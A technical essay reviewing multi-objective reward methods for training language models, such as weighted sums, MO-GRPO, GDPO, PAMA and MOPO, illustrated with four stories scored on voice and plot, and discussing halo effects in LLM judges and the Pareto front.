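Two components are perfectly correlated when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, such as plot = 0.5 × voice + 3. A story with a higher voice score then always has a higher plot score, so the vector ranks stories as a scalar reward would. Dominance ranks every pair except exact ties, the Pareto front contains only the top-scoring story and any tied with it, and every weighted sum with positive weights gives the same ranking.

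The more weakly two components correlate, the more pairs they leave unranked. For two normally distributed components with correlation ρ, the chance that a random pair is unranked is arccos(ρ)/π. This is 50% at ρ = 0, 33% at 0.5, 14% at 0.9 and under 5% at 0.99. But unranked pairs don't prove that the components carry separate information. If "voice" and "plot" both measure overall quality with independent errors and correlate at 0.9, 14% of pairs will still be unranked from measurement error alone. Scoring the same stories again would help reveal this, since many of the unranked pairs would change.

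Some correlation between a judge's grades is genuine, because good writers tend to do several things well. Halo is the extra correlation caused by the judge's general impression affecting every grade. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo in 12 models that graded 977 Brazilian student essays on five competencies. After the effects of essay quality, judge severity and competency difficulty were removed, the remaining correlations between a model's grades averaged 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across models.

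A first comparison suggested that the models might show more halo than human raters, but the raters had graded different essays on different traits. When Sunkavalli had the models grade two sets of English essays on the traits that trained raters had used, the models showed less halo. On one set, median halo for the models was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. He regards the question as unresolved, because halo estimates depend heavily on the method of calculation. Still, replacing a model with human judges may not make the components more independent. Asking the model for each grade in a separate call did reduce median halo, from 0.31 to 0.16, in a test on six cheaper models.

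The models also differed in severity by up to 219 points on the exam's 1,000-point scale. If one judge scores every output on a given component, a constant difference cancels and does not affect dominance. It would matter if the judge changed during training, and Sunkavalli found that switching to a newer version of a model changed average scores by as much as 133 points.

Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, looked for the same kind of contamination in other writing, including 1,056 short stories that people had rated on six qualities. To test a model's coherence scores, for example, they grouped stories by their human coherence score and split each group in half. One half contained the stories whose other human scores differed most from their coherence score, and the other half contained the rest. They then combined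 the corresponding halves from all the groups into two sets. If the model's scores depend only on coherence, they should match the human coherence scores about equally well in both sets.

Most judges did worse where the qualities diverged. On the stories, the average gap in correlation was between 6 and 19 points, on a scale where 100 is perfect, depending on the model and the judging method. GPT-5.4 Mini had the best results across all the tasks, but its gap on stories was 11 points, and the effect was statistically significant for five of the six qualities. Telling judges to ignore the other qualities did not help consistently. When Li and Chaturvedi deleted irrelevant remarks from a judge's written reasoning before it gave a final score, the gap on stories shrank by about one point at most.

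These errors matter most for works like A and B, whose strengths are uneven. If a judge gives A's plot a 7 instead of a 4 because it likes A's voice, and gives B's voice a 7 instead of a 4 because it likes B's plot, the stories look more alike than they are. If the judge inflates only A's score, and gives B's plot a 7 instead of a 9 because B's voice is dull, A dominates B.

Separate scores are useful only if each one measures the quality it is named after. Tutone and colleagues compared human and model scores for 100 stories from an online writing forum and 100 by recent AI models. A group of 115 people supplied 441 sets of ratings on 11 qualities, and Llama 3.3 70B scored the same qualities in separate calls. On the human-written stories, the rank correlation between model and human scores was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Among the automatic measures,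 the Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with human ratings of creativity, and the correlations for perplexity were mostly negative. Each story had only about two human ratings, so the human averages are noisy. That would lower any correlation, but noise alone does not explain why the correlation was so much higher for elaboration than for surprise.

The model judge gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for six of the qualities, including originality and overall creativity. A component with the same value for every output cannot rank one output above another or make two outputs incomparable. People did not share the judge's high opinion of the AI stories, giving them an average of 3.27 for creativity, close to the 3.16 they gave the human stories. A developer who used this judge to train a similar model could have an 11-entry reward vector in which more than half the entries had no effect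 on how outputs compared.

### What agreement between human judges shows

Human judges of creative work agree more than expected by chance, but far from completely. For the comic stories the writing students graded, Marco and colleagues cite an agreement score of 0.48, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Each story had only two raters, and their shared training may have raised the figure. Sunkavalli reports correlations of 0.62 to 0.77 between pairs of trained raters grading school essays.

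Many datasets of creative preferences leave out the difficult pairs. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese. Annotators with eight hours of training graded each text from 0 to 3. A pair was included only if at least two of three annotators favored the same text and the score gap was at least one point. Some pairs that split the annotators two to one can meet these criteria, but any pair that most annotators graded as equal is excluded. Two works that are excellent in different ways would usually both get a 3 and be excluded.

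Standard reward models chose the annotators' preferred text only 52.7% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. One model that writes out its reasoning before choosing reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. Ying and colleagues credit the reasoning, but the other two models of that kind scored between 50% and 63%. They also criticize LitBench, a creative writing benchmark that uses Reddit votes to indicate quality, because votes depend on a story's popularity and posting time as well as its merit.

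If judges agree that one story is better, that is some evidence that the two are comparable. Disagreement is harder to interpret. It may come from careless reading, different tastes, two equally good stories, or incomparable stories between which each judge picked almost at random. Judges can also agree that two stories are incomparable. If three critics all did so, a form with only the question "Which is better?" would record three arbitrary choices, and a numerical grade would record a tie.

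Researchers could separate some of these explanations by giving the same readers the small-improvement test and letting them answer "neither". An agreement score for A and B alone cannot separate them.

### Qualities nobody listed

A list of criteria is fixed before anyone reads the work, so even accurate scores can miss what makes it remarkable. Suppose a new story, E, tells its plot entirely through the index of an imaginary book. It scores 5 for voice and 5 for plot, so story C, with 6 for each, dominates it. No choice of weights for voice and plot can put E ahead. If E is remarkable for its form, ranking it below C is a mistake. Adding a component for form, on which E scores 9 and C scores 5, would leave the two unranked.

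Leaving components out of a reward vector makes too many works look definitely worse than others. Adding a missing component can turn a dominated story into an unranked one, but it cannot rank a pair that was already unranked. The works most at risk are those that succeed in unexpected ways, and critics often value these most. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their 17 features leave out narrative framing and references to other texts.

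Making the list longer is a limited solution, because a list long enough to cover every possible virtue would leave almost all pairs unranked. If the components are independent, two of them rank half of all pairs, but eleven rank only one pair in 1,024.

A better reply is to add an entry for overall quality. This entry would be a scalar reward if used alone, but as one component among several it only has to keep E from being dominated. It works if the judge notices what is special about E. The human readers in the study by Tutone and colleagues might have noticed, because their ratings of overall creativity were closely related to novelty, originality and surprise. The model's ratings of overall creativity were most closely related to elaboration and showed no correlation with surprise, so a model's score for overall quality could easily fail to reflect E's achievement.

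The strongest reply is to use readers as components. A reader can love E for its form without having a name for that form, and one reader who prefers E to C is enough to stop C from dominating E. The components have to be actual readers, or predictions of readers' preferences that don't depend on a fixed set of features. A classifier trained on 17 text measures would bring back the closed list. Large panels also have the same problem as long lists of criteria, because one dissenting reader in a hundred can leave a masterpiece and a hopeless story unranked.

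## Weighted sums and user-set weights

A developer who has separate scores for voice and plot usually multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. The model then trains on the total exactly as it would on any other scalar reward. For components r₁ to r_K with weights w₁ to w_K, the reward is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K.

Williams (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, notes that a weighted sum in theory gains nothing over using one reward function from the start, because the sum is itself one reward function. In practice, however, several narrow scores are easier to specify than one broad score, and a developer can change a weight without collecting new ratings. Paunova (2025) observes in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* that using fixed weights assumes a single correct trade-off. People who use the same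 model may want different trade-offs, so researchers have looked for ways to let users set the weights.

### The story that no weighting selects

Let w be the weight on voice, anywhere from 0 to 1, and let plot have the remaining 1 − w. The four stories then score:

- A: 9w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 5w
- B: 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w
- C: 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6
- D: 5w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + w

The totals for A and B always add up to 13, so the larger is at least 6.5. C always scores 6, so it never comes first. It beats A when w is below 0.4 and B when w is above 0.6, but no weight meets both conditions.

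An output on the Pareto front is supported if it is best under some weighted sum, and unsupported otherwise. A and B are supported. C is unsupported because, on a graph of voice against plot, it lies below the straight line from A to B. A story that scored 7 on both would lie above the line and would win at any weight between 0.4 and 0.6. A weighted sum can therefore select a balanced story, but only if that story scores at least as well as a blend of the one-sided ones.

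Moving w from 0 to 1 produces five of the eight complete rankings that agree with dominance. It never produces the three that put C first.

C comes closest to the leading story at equal weights, where the gap is 0.5. Even then, an ideal model that writes A and C equally often before training at β = 0.1 writes A 148 times as often as C afterward.

Whether an output is supported also depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect dominance. Suppose the panel decides that every 4 was too generous and changes it to a 2. A now has 9 and 2, B has 2 and 9, and C still has 6 and 6. No dominance comparison among the four stories changes, but at equal weights C now wins with 6 against 5.5. Ratings out of ten rarely establish whether the step from 4 to 6 is worth as much as the step from 6 to 8, so C's exclusion may be due more to the rating scale than to the story itself.

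Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, argue that trying all the weighted sums covers a significant part of the Pareto front. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, reply in effect that weighted sums often miss the parts of the front that bend inward, where C lies. Neither group measured how many good pieces of writing are unsupported.

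### From one model per weighting to one model for everyone

The first approach, multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate model for each set of weights. If the weights move in steps of 0.1, two components allow 11 settings, three allow 66 and five allow 1,001. Training a model for each soon takes too much compute.

Rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, need only one model per component. A user who wants 70% voice and 30% plot gets a network in which every parameter is 0.7 times its value in the voice model plus 0.3 times its value in the plot model. The developer has to store all the specialist models and mix them again for each new setting.

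MODPO, from the same year, applied weights to direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on pairs of outputs, making the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one, without first fitting a separate reward model. MODPO still required a new model for each set of weights.

Wang and colleagues' method, directional preference alignment, puts the weights in the prompt so one model can serve users with different preferences. A user might ask for the answer that maximizes 0.8 × helpfulness − 0.6 × verbosity. During training, the language model writes several answers for a random prompt and a random set of weights, a reward model scores them, and the language model trains on the answer with the highest weighted score. In the paper's example, a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* has 140 characters, compared with 869 from a model trained with ordinary DPO. A negative weight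 is useful for qualities that some readers want less of, such as length or ornament.

Two related methods, SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context, put desired scores in the prompt instead of weights. Wang and colleagues object that a user may then request an impossible combination, such as a very helpful summary with almost no words, and get unpredictable results. Weights avoid this problem because some output always has the highest weighted sum.

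### Training a model to follow the weights

The method of Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, shows most simply what the weights do. They call it MO-ODPO. Each training step has four parts:

1. The algorithm draws random weights, such as 0.3 for voice and 0.7 for plot, and writes them in front of the prompt.
2. The model writes two outputs.
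3. Reward models score both outputs on every component, without seeing the weights.
4. The algorithm labels the output with the larger weighted sum y⁺ and the other y⁻, and updates the model to reduce the DPO loss.

The loss is

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] ),

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the model before training. It falls as y⁺ gains probability relative to y⁻.

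Suppose the two outputs are A and B. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, B wins by 7.5 to 5.5. With the weights reversed, A wins by the same margin. The label for this pair therefore depends on the weights, unlike the label for A and D. At equal weights A and B tie, and the algorithm as written labels the second output in the pair as better. Exact ties are rare with real reward models, but the algorithm cannot record a tie.

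Gupta and colleagues trained small versions of Google's PaLM 2 on chat, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the reward components, and on summarization, with quality and factual accuracy as the components. They plotted the average rewards at 11 weight settings, and MO-ODPO's curve dominated those of every alternative except a soup of specialist models also trained with online DPO. The specialists scored higher on their own components but gave worse trade-offs. In a separate test of 1,000 responses judged by Gemini 1.0 Ultra, MO-ODPO's win rates were 3–15% higher than those of the other methods.

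Models do not always follow the weights. When most of the training weights were near 0 or 1, the chat model learned to be either helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. When most were near the middle, the summarization model gave almost the same trade-off at every setting. A suitable mix of training weights fixed both problems, but Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weights can "guide the outcomes but not guarantee them". In the *Vector Policy Optimization* study, whose method rewards sets of outputs, a weight-conditioned model also collapsed.

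He and colleagues use a simple game, in which an agent can catch fish or gather wood, to illustrate another difficulty. They trained agents on nine different weighted sums of the two rewards. The results did not move steadily from fish to wood as the weights changed, because one reward often dominated. The four stories show why this can happen. B ranks first at every weight on voice below 0.5 and A at every weight above it, so a user who moves that weight from 0 to 1 sees the best story change only once.

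Their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), also writes the weights in front of the prompt. It trains on the weighted sum but subtracts a penalty,

max(0, MSE(average reward vector, weights) − φ),

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two vectors and φ is the difference that the developer will tolerate. The weights now have two jobs. A setting of 0.3 and 0.7 describes the user's priorities and is also a target for the model's average scores.

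The weighted sum and the penalty may require different changes to the model. At each step, the algorithm finds the shortest blend of their two gradients. If its length is above zero, the blend is a direction that improves both objectives. Otherwise, no small step improves both. Finding this blend exactly would take too much computation for a large language model, so MOC uses an approximation that lets a 7-billion-parameter model train on one graphics card.

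Scores above the target also count as errors. If we divide the panel's scores by ten and set both weights to 0.5, the closest story to the target is D, the only one that other stories dominate, so the weighted sum has to keep the quality up.

He and colleagues tested MOC on Llama models with two pairs of rewards, humor with helpfulness and harmlessness with helpfulness. Kendall's tau is 1 when the average rewards are in the same order as the weights. Hypervolume is the area of score combinations that at least one result dominates, so a larger area means a better or wider front.

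| Method | Kendall's tau (humor, harmlessness) | Hypervolume (humor) | Hypervolume (harmlessness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 1.00, 1.00 | 14.2 | 10.2 |
| One model per weighting | 1.00, 1.00 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Rewarded soups | 1.00, 0.96 | 6.1 | 8.9 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.78, 0.91 | 6.7 | 9.3 |

Separate models followed the weights as well as MOC did, but MOC's scores were higher and more varied, especially for humor. That comparison slightly favors MOC because it had 11 settings to cover the area, while the separate models had five. MOC also beat Rewards-in-Context in most tests with weights that neither had seen in training. Reward models scored the outputs, and He and colleagues acknowledge that human judges would provide stronger evidence.

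Each point on these curves is an average over many outputs. A model that writes A half the time and B the other half averages 6.5 for voice and 6.5 for plot, better than C on both. A model can therefore produce a smooth curve of averages without ever writing a balanced story.

### Components with unequal spread

The weights a developer sets may differ from the effective weights in training. GRPO sums the components and then normalizes only the total, so a component whose scores hardly vary has little effect on which outputs score highest.

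*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if the components are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between component i and the advantage is σ_i/σ, where σ_i is the component's standard deviation and σ is that of the total. Suppose a developer gives voice and plot equal weights, but voice scores have a standard deviation of 5 and plot scores have one of 1. The total then has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, so voice correlates with the advantage at 0.98 and plot at only 0.20.

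In one experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more, and GRPO raised them at the expense of accuracy. The share of outputs that weren't in Chinese rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7%.

Their remedy, MO-GRPO, normalizes each component separately and then adds the results:

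advantage = (r₁ − mean₁)/sd₁ + (r₂ − mean₂)/sd₂ + …

With MO-GRPO, two uncorrelated components each correlate with the advantage at about 0.71, whatever their original spread. Only 5.6% of the outputs weren't in Chinese. When the same model translated into Japanese, GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time after MO-GRPO and 35.6% after GRPO.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the same separate normalization in *GDPO*, a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and then rescale the totals across the whole training batch. They were more concerned about the information GRPO loses in a group of two, where it keeps only the sign of the difference between the two totals. If one output fails two tests, the other gets an advantage of 0.71 by the paper's formula, whether it passes one test or both. GDPO raises the advantage for passing both to 1.41, before the batch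 rescaling.

GDPO outperformed GRPO on several tasks. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools, its average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Another small model, trained to give short answers, reached 29.4% accuracy with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. It had scored 29.8% before training, but with far longer answers. Other papers have adopted the method, including *APE* (2026), which rewrites prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions with a search engine.

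GDPO normalizes each reward component separately but then adds them up, so opposite strengths can still cancel out, as they can under GRPO. Liu and colleagues mention a group of three outputs, of which two pass only the first test and one passes only the second. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives every output an advantage of zero. They expect GDPO to preserve the difference, but with equal weights it also gives every output zero, because the first test contributes 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 and the second contributes −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15.

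For the four stories, separate normalization creates a preference that nobody expressed:

| Story | Advantage from the total | Advantage with separate normalization |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| D | −1.68 | −1.39 |

A and B tie under equal weights, but A now comes out ahead because the plot scores in this group are slightly more spread out than the voice scores, so one point of plot counts for less. If we replace D with a story that scores 4 for voice and 5 for plot, the advantages of A and B swap, putting B ahead. Changing a weak story that nobody would choose therefore changes which of two good stories the model learns to write more often.

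One way to avoid this is to estimate each component's mean and spread once and keep them fixed. Ichihara and colleagues tried this on Japanese translation, and it kept readability from dominating almost as well as MO-GRPO did. This suggests that a sensible scale matters more than normalizing within each group. But the right scale may vary between kinds of text, as it did between their translation datasets.

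Even after normalization, changing a weight may have little effect when one component is much easier to improve than another. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correct answers at 1 and lowered the weight on short answers from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. With GDPO, the share of AIME answers over the length limit changed by 1.3 and 0.6 percentage points, and it clearly rose only when the weight was lowered to 0.25. Rewarding short answers only when they were correct worked better, raising AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%. That rule gives correctness priority over brevity, which no weighted sum of the original scores can do in the same way.

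### Why the formula seemed not to matter in 2024

Ranking by a weighted sum never selects C, but ranking by the lower of the two scores does, so a model's behavior should depend on which formula the developer uses. Williams found little sign of this in 2024. He had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare pairs of answers on 12 principles, such as factuality, toxicity and sycophancy, and trained a separate preference model for each principle. He combined the 12 scores in seven ways, including a weighted sum, the lowest score, the median and the geometric mean.

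Every combination did better than a single preference model. Williams compared the formulas by using each to train GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019, and having GPT-4-Turbo judge the results. The differences between the formulas were "indistinguishable from noise".

Williams suggests that the benefit comes from splitting a broad judgment into simpler ones, and that recombining them is less important. This explains why all seven formulas beat the single model, but not why they performed equally well.

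Correlations between the components could explain why different formulas favor similar answers. If all the scores are positive, the lowest score, the median and the geometric mean never put a dominated answer ahead of the one that dominates it, so these three can order two answers in opposite ways only if neither dominates the other. Another of the seven formulas can put a dominated answer ahead because it subtracts a penalty for variance between the scores. With a large enough penalty, an answer that scores 10 and 6 loses to one that scores 6 and 6. If the 12 components were independent, almost every pair of answers would be unranked, with neither dominating the other. But Williams found fairly strong correlations between some of the principles. If answers that are more factual also tend to be more relevant and easier to understand, most reasonable formulas will favor the same ones.

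The comparison may also have been too crude. GPT-2-medium may have been too weak to respond to small differences between rewards, and the judge had to name a winner for every pair.

In creative writing, one formula might lead a model to write stories like C, while another might lead it to write stories like A. If the stories are incomparable, judges who must choose might pick each about half the time, as they would if the two models were identical. Win rates alone cannot distinguish these cases, but comparing the stories could.

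Correlation seems the most likely explanation for Williams's result, because many chat answers are simply better than others. The result would carry over less well to accomplished stories with different strengths. The benefit of splitting up the judgment also shrank with larger models, so the experiment is weak evidence about how current models would respond to different formulas.

### What a user's weights can express

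Each setting of the weights ranks all the stories, apart from ties, so no single setting shows which stories are incomparable. Comparing totals across all settings recovers the whole partial order, because one story dominates another exactly when it has the higher total at every weight strictly between 0 and 1. A and B change places at 0.5, so they are incomparable, while C stays ahead of D throughout and therefore dominates it.

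A user who chooses one setting sees only one of these rankings, which suits a user with settled priorities. A weighted sum also handles lopsided pairs better than dominance does. Dominance leaves B and D unranked, but a weighted sum places B above D at any weight on voice below 0.83.

User-set weights work much less well for a reader who admires A's voice and B's plot, because any single set of weights fails the small-improvement test, as every scalar reward does. The reader could pass the test by giving a range of weights instead, such as the 0.45 to 0.55 on voice used to illustrate the vagueness view.

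MO-ODPO and MOC accept only one set of weights at a time. A developer could run either model at both ends of the weight range. Even if the model followed the weights perfectly, it would return B at one end and A at the other, but never C, and someone would still have to choose between A and B.

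## Optimizing toward the Pareto front without fixed weights

A reader who can't say whether A or B is better will also struggle to choose a weight for voice. Even readers with firm preferences may not know what the number means. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, ask what a preference of "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would imply. Several recent methods try to reach the Pareto front without making users choose weights, but the developer still makes other choices that affect which stories the model writes.

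### Hypervolume and the Chebyshev rule

Hypervolume is the size of the dominated area, measured from a reference point that a developer usually sets at or below the worst scores. On a graph of voice against plot, each story covers the rectangle between that point and its own scores. With the reference point at zero, A and B each cover 36. Their rectangles overlap by 16, so together they cover 56. C adds 4, raising the total to 60. D adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside A's.

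Hypervolume therefore gives a developer a reason to keep C, which no weighted sum ranks first. The strength of that reason depends on the reference point:

| Reference point | Area lost without A | Area lost without B | Area lost without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

C is the least valuable of the three stories in the first row and the only valuable one in the last row, although no story's scores have changed.

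The Chebyshev rule scores each story by how far it falls short of an ideal point, often the best score on each component. Here the ideal is 9 for both voice and plot, which no story achieves. Only the larger shortfall counts. With equal weights, A falls 5 short on plot, B falls 5 short on voice and C falls 3 short on both, so C wins. If w is the weight on voice, the rule looks for the story with the smallest value of

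max( w × (9 − voice), (1 − w) × (9 − plot) ).

B wins when w is below 0.375, C wins between 0.375 and 0.625, and A wins above 0.625. A weighted sum would switch directly from B to A at 0.5.

Unlike a weighted sum with positive weights, the Chebyshev rule can tie a draft with one that dominates it. With equal weights, D ties with A, which dominates it, because both fall 5 short on plot. Adding a small multiple of the total shortfall, 5 for A and 9 for D, breaks the tie. The rule is still a scalarization, so it fails the small-improvement test.

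### PAMA and Pareto stationary points

Each component has a gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the component's average score fastest. Like MOC, an older technique called multiple-gradient descent combines these gradients, with the weights chosen to add up to 1 and make the result as short as possible.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, the voice gradient is (1, 0) and the plot gradient is (0, 1). The shortest blend is (0.5, 0.5), which improves both components equally. If the panel doubled all its voice scores, the voice gradient would become (2, 0). The shortest blend would then be (0.4, 0.8), with only 20% of the weight on voice, and the step would favor plot. The scale of the scores therefore has the same effect as a weight, even though nobody chose one.

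He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, estimate that choosing the blend for ten components and ten billion parameters takes about 10¹² operations. Their algorithm, PAMA, needs about ten. It replaces the gradients with advantages, which measure how much better an output did than expected:

1. The model writes responses, and reward models score them on every component.
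2. PAMA estimates each response's advantage on each component and changes any negative advantage to zero.
3. It also uses zero if the response's probability has already risen past a set limit.
4. It finds the weights that bring the blend of advantages closest to zero.
5. It trains the model using that blend.

Once negative advantages are set to 0, the solution to step 4 puts all the weight on the smallest advantage. Suppose the expected score is 5 for both voice and plot. C has advantages of 1 and 1, so its blend is 1. A has advantages of 4 and −1, which become 4 and 0, so its blend is 0, as is B's. If PAMA applies the rule to each story separately, it makes only C more likely. If it computes one blend for a whole batch, it puts all the weight on the component with the smaller average advantage and may favor A or B. He and Maghsudi leave the averages out of their derivation, so we can't tell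 from it which of these PAMA does.

PAMA provably converges to a Pareto stationary point if the objectives are smooth, the rewards are bounded and the steps are small enough. At such a point, some weighted average of the gradients equals zero, so to first order, no direction of change improves every objective at once. The paper's abstract describes this as a point where no objective can improve without making another worse. That is closer to Pareto optimality, which requires that no other available model dominates this one. The paper's formal definition is more careful and describes stationarity as a necessary condition for optimality.

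A stationary model can be far from optimal. Suppose a model with one parameter averages 5 for voice and 4 for plot, the same scores as D. Slightly increasing the parameter improves voice and hurts plot, and slightly decreasing it does the reverse. The two gradients therefore have opposite signs, so some blend of them is zero and the model is stationary. A much larger change might produce a model that averages 6 on both, but the local gradients can't show this. Even a model whose plots are worse than those of all similar models can be stationary, because its plot gradient is zero and the blend can put all the weight on plot. The starting point partly determines which stationary point a run reaches.

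He and Maghsudi first trained GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, to write long, positive film reviews. PAMA scored 2.32 for sentiment and 1.42 for length, compared with 1.62 and 1.23 for a fixed weighted sum. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to give harmless, long answers, using one random seed:

| Method | Harmlessness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| PAMA | 0.44 | 3.14 |
| Fixed weighted sum | −0.13 | 5.35 |
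| Approximate multiple-gradient descent | −0.28 | 9.08 |

Ranking the methods by length reverses their ranking by harmlessness, so no method dominates another. Calling PAMA's result a favorable trade-off, as He and Maghsudi do, assumes that harmlessness matters more than length. The length reward is the number of characters divided by 140, and adding the two rewards would put PAMA last.

### Accepting a loss on one component

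Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, argue that methods like PAMA get stuck because they won't let one component get worse for a while. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), discounts a loss on one component when the others gain enough. It still takes a set of weights as input. Each update has four steps:

1. PLC estimates an advantage for every component.
2. For each component with a negative advantage, it computes a surplus S, a weighted sum of the other components' advantages.
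3. If S is zero or more, it multiplies the negative advantage by 2σ(−S/τ), a number between 0 and 1. The temperature τ controls how quickly the discount grows with S.
4. It adds up the weighted advantages and trains the model on the total.

With equal weights, a temperature of 0.5, the same expected scores of 5, and each story treated as a single step, an ordinary weighted sum gives A a total of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. PLC multiplies A's loss on plot by less than 0.001, which raises the total to almost 2. B's total rises in the same way, while C's stays at 1. PLC therefore increases the advantage of one-sided stories over C, whereas PAMA's rule, applied to each story separately, favors only C. The two methods can thus push a model toward opposite kinds of story, even though both aim for the same front.

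Tan and colleagues define a trap as a stationary point where worsening one component would still bring a significant gain on the others. But many good trade-offs also fit this definition. Suppose a model's average scores depend on one parameter x, with voice = 9 − (x − 1)² and plot = 9 − (x + 1)². At x = 0 both averages are 8, and the model is Pareto-optimal because no other value of x improves one without lowering the other. Yet lowering x would raise plot and lower voice, so this point counts as a trap unless the threshold for a significant gain is high. The proof that PLC escapes traps assumes that the weighted total curves upward in the direction of escape. In this example it curves downward, so the proof does not apply.

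In the main test, Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to be helpful and harmless, and DeepSeek-V3.2 graded the answers from 0 to 10. With equal weights, PLC averaged 7.49, compared with 7.03 for GAPO, a multiple-gradient method, and 6.49 for Rewards-in-Context. PLC scored higher than both on helpfulness and on harmlessness. It did not dominate one of the models trained on a single reward, because that model scored 5.79 for helpfulness and PLC scored 5.71.

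On another dataset, PLC's hypervolume was about 32% larger than that of Rewards-in-Context. The reference point was the worst value observed on each component across all experiments, which corresponds to (4, 4) in the story example. Adding or removing a poor competitor could therefore change that percentage. PLC was sensitive to temperature. Its total reward at five temperatures from 0.01 to 5 was 2.68, 2.72, 1.66, 2.38 and 1.77, with no clear trend. The setting listed in the paper, 0.5, had the lowest total of the five.

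### Weights that change during training

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to adjust training as it proceeds. They tested both mainly on math problems with Qwen3-8B, using rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

The first method starts with weights that a person has chosen. After each training step, it measures the model's average scores on a validation set and calculates Δ, the hypervolume they add to that of earlier versions. It then multiplies the rewards in the next step by

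0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(Δ),

which is 0.5 when there is no growth and approaches 2 when growth is large. If earlier versions averaged the same scores as A and B, a new version that averages the same as C adds 4, and the multiplier is almost exactly 2. Dividing every score by ten shrinks the added area to 0.04 and the multiplier to 0.56. The scale of the scores again affects training.

The multiplier applies equally to every output, so it changes the size of the update but not which outputs have the highest rewards. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the multiplier. Lu and colleagues tested the method against fixed weights in nine settings, and it did better on all three measures in four of them. One of those four used GRPO, and unless their version departs from the standard formula, that result is most likely due to chance.

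The second method needs no weights from a person and normally starts with equal ones. At each step it computes

influence of component i = gradient of i · (sum of all the gradients),

where the dot is the inner product, which is larger when two gradients are long and point the same way. The method multiplies each weight by an exponential of the component's influence, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With gradients of (2, 0) for voice and (0, 1) for plot, the influences are 4 and 1, so weight moves toward voice. Multiple-gradient descent would give voice only 20% of the weight in the same situation. The starting weights continue to matter, because the ratio between two weights at any later step is their starting ratio multiplied by the effect of all the updates.

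With GRPO, the second method reached 83.6% accuracy, an average length of 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.98. Fixed weights that favored accuracy also reached 83.6%, but with 831 tokens and a clarity score of 0.95. The method's weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight removed went to accuracy, which took longer to learn. With RLOO, another training algorithm, the method's answers were shorter and clearer than those from any of the fixed weights, but its accuracy was 82%, compared with 83% for the best fixed weights. Moving weight toward whatever still has room to improve makes sense when a program can check every reward, but in fiction it could shift weight toward a component that a reader cares little about.

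### Floors under the other components

MOPO, the method of Agnihotri and colleagues, maximizes one primary component and sets a floor for each of the others. It learns from pairs of outputs with a separate preference label for each component, so it needs no reward scores. If voice is the primary component, the problem is to maximize

P(preferred for voice) − τ × KL(trained model ‖ reference model),

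while keeping P(preferred for plot) at or above a floor b. Both probabilities come from comparisons with outputs of the model that generated the data. Since a finite dataset gives uncertain estimates, MOPO applies the floor to a deliberately low estimate of the plot preference.

A floor on the plot score, applied to each story separately, can select C. C has the best voice among stories that score at least 5 for plot. Lowering the floor to 4 selects A, and raising it to 7 selects B.

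But MOPO's floor applies to an average. Suppose we use the panel's scores instead of preference probabilities and set the floor for plot at 6. A model that always writes C averages 6 for both plot and voice. A model that writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time also averages 6 for plot but 7 for voice, so it wins without ever writing C.

The formula for the ideal model explains this result:

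π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp( (voice + λ × plot) / τ ).

MOPO enforces the floor on plot through a weight, λ, which it raises when the plot score is below the floor and lowers when the score is above it. C can't come first at any value of λ.

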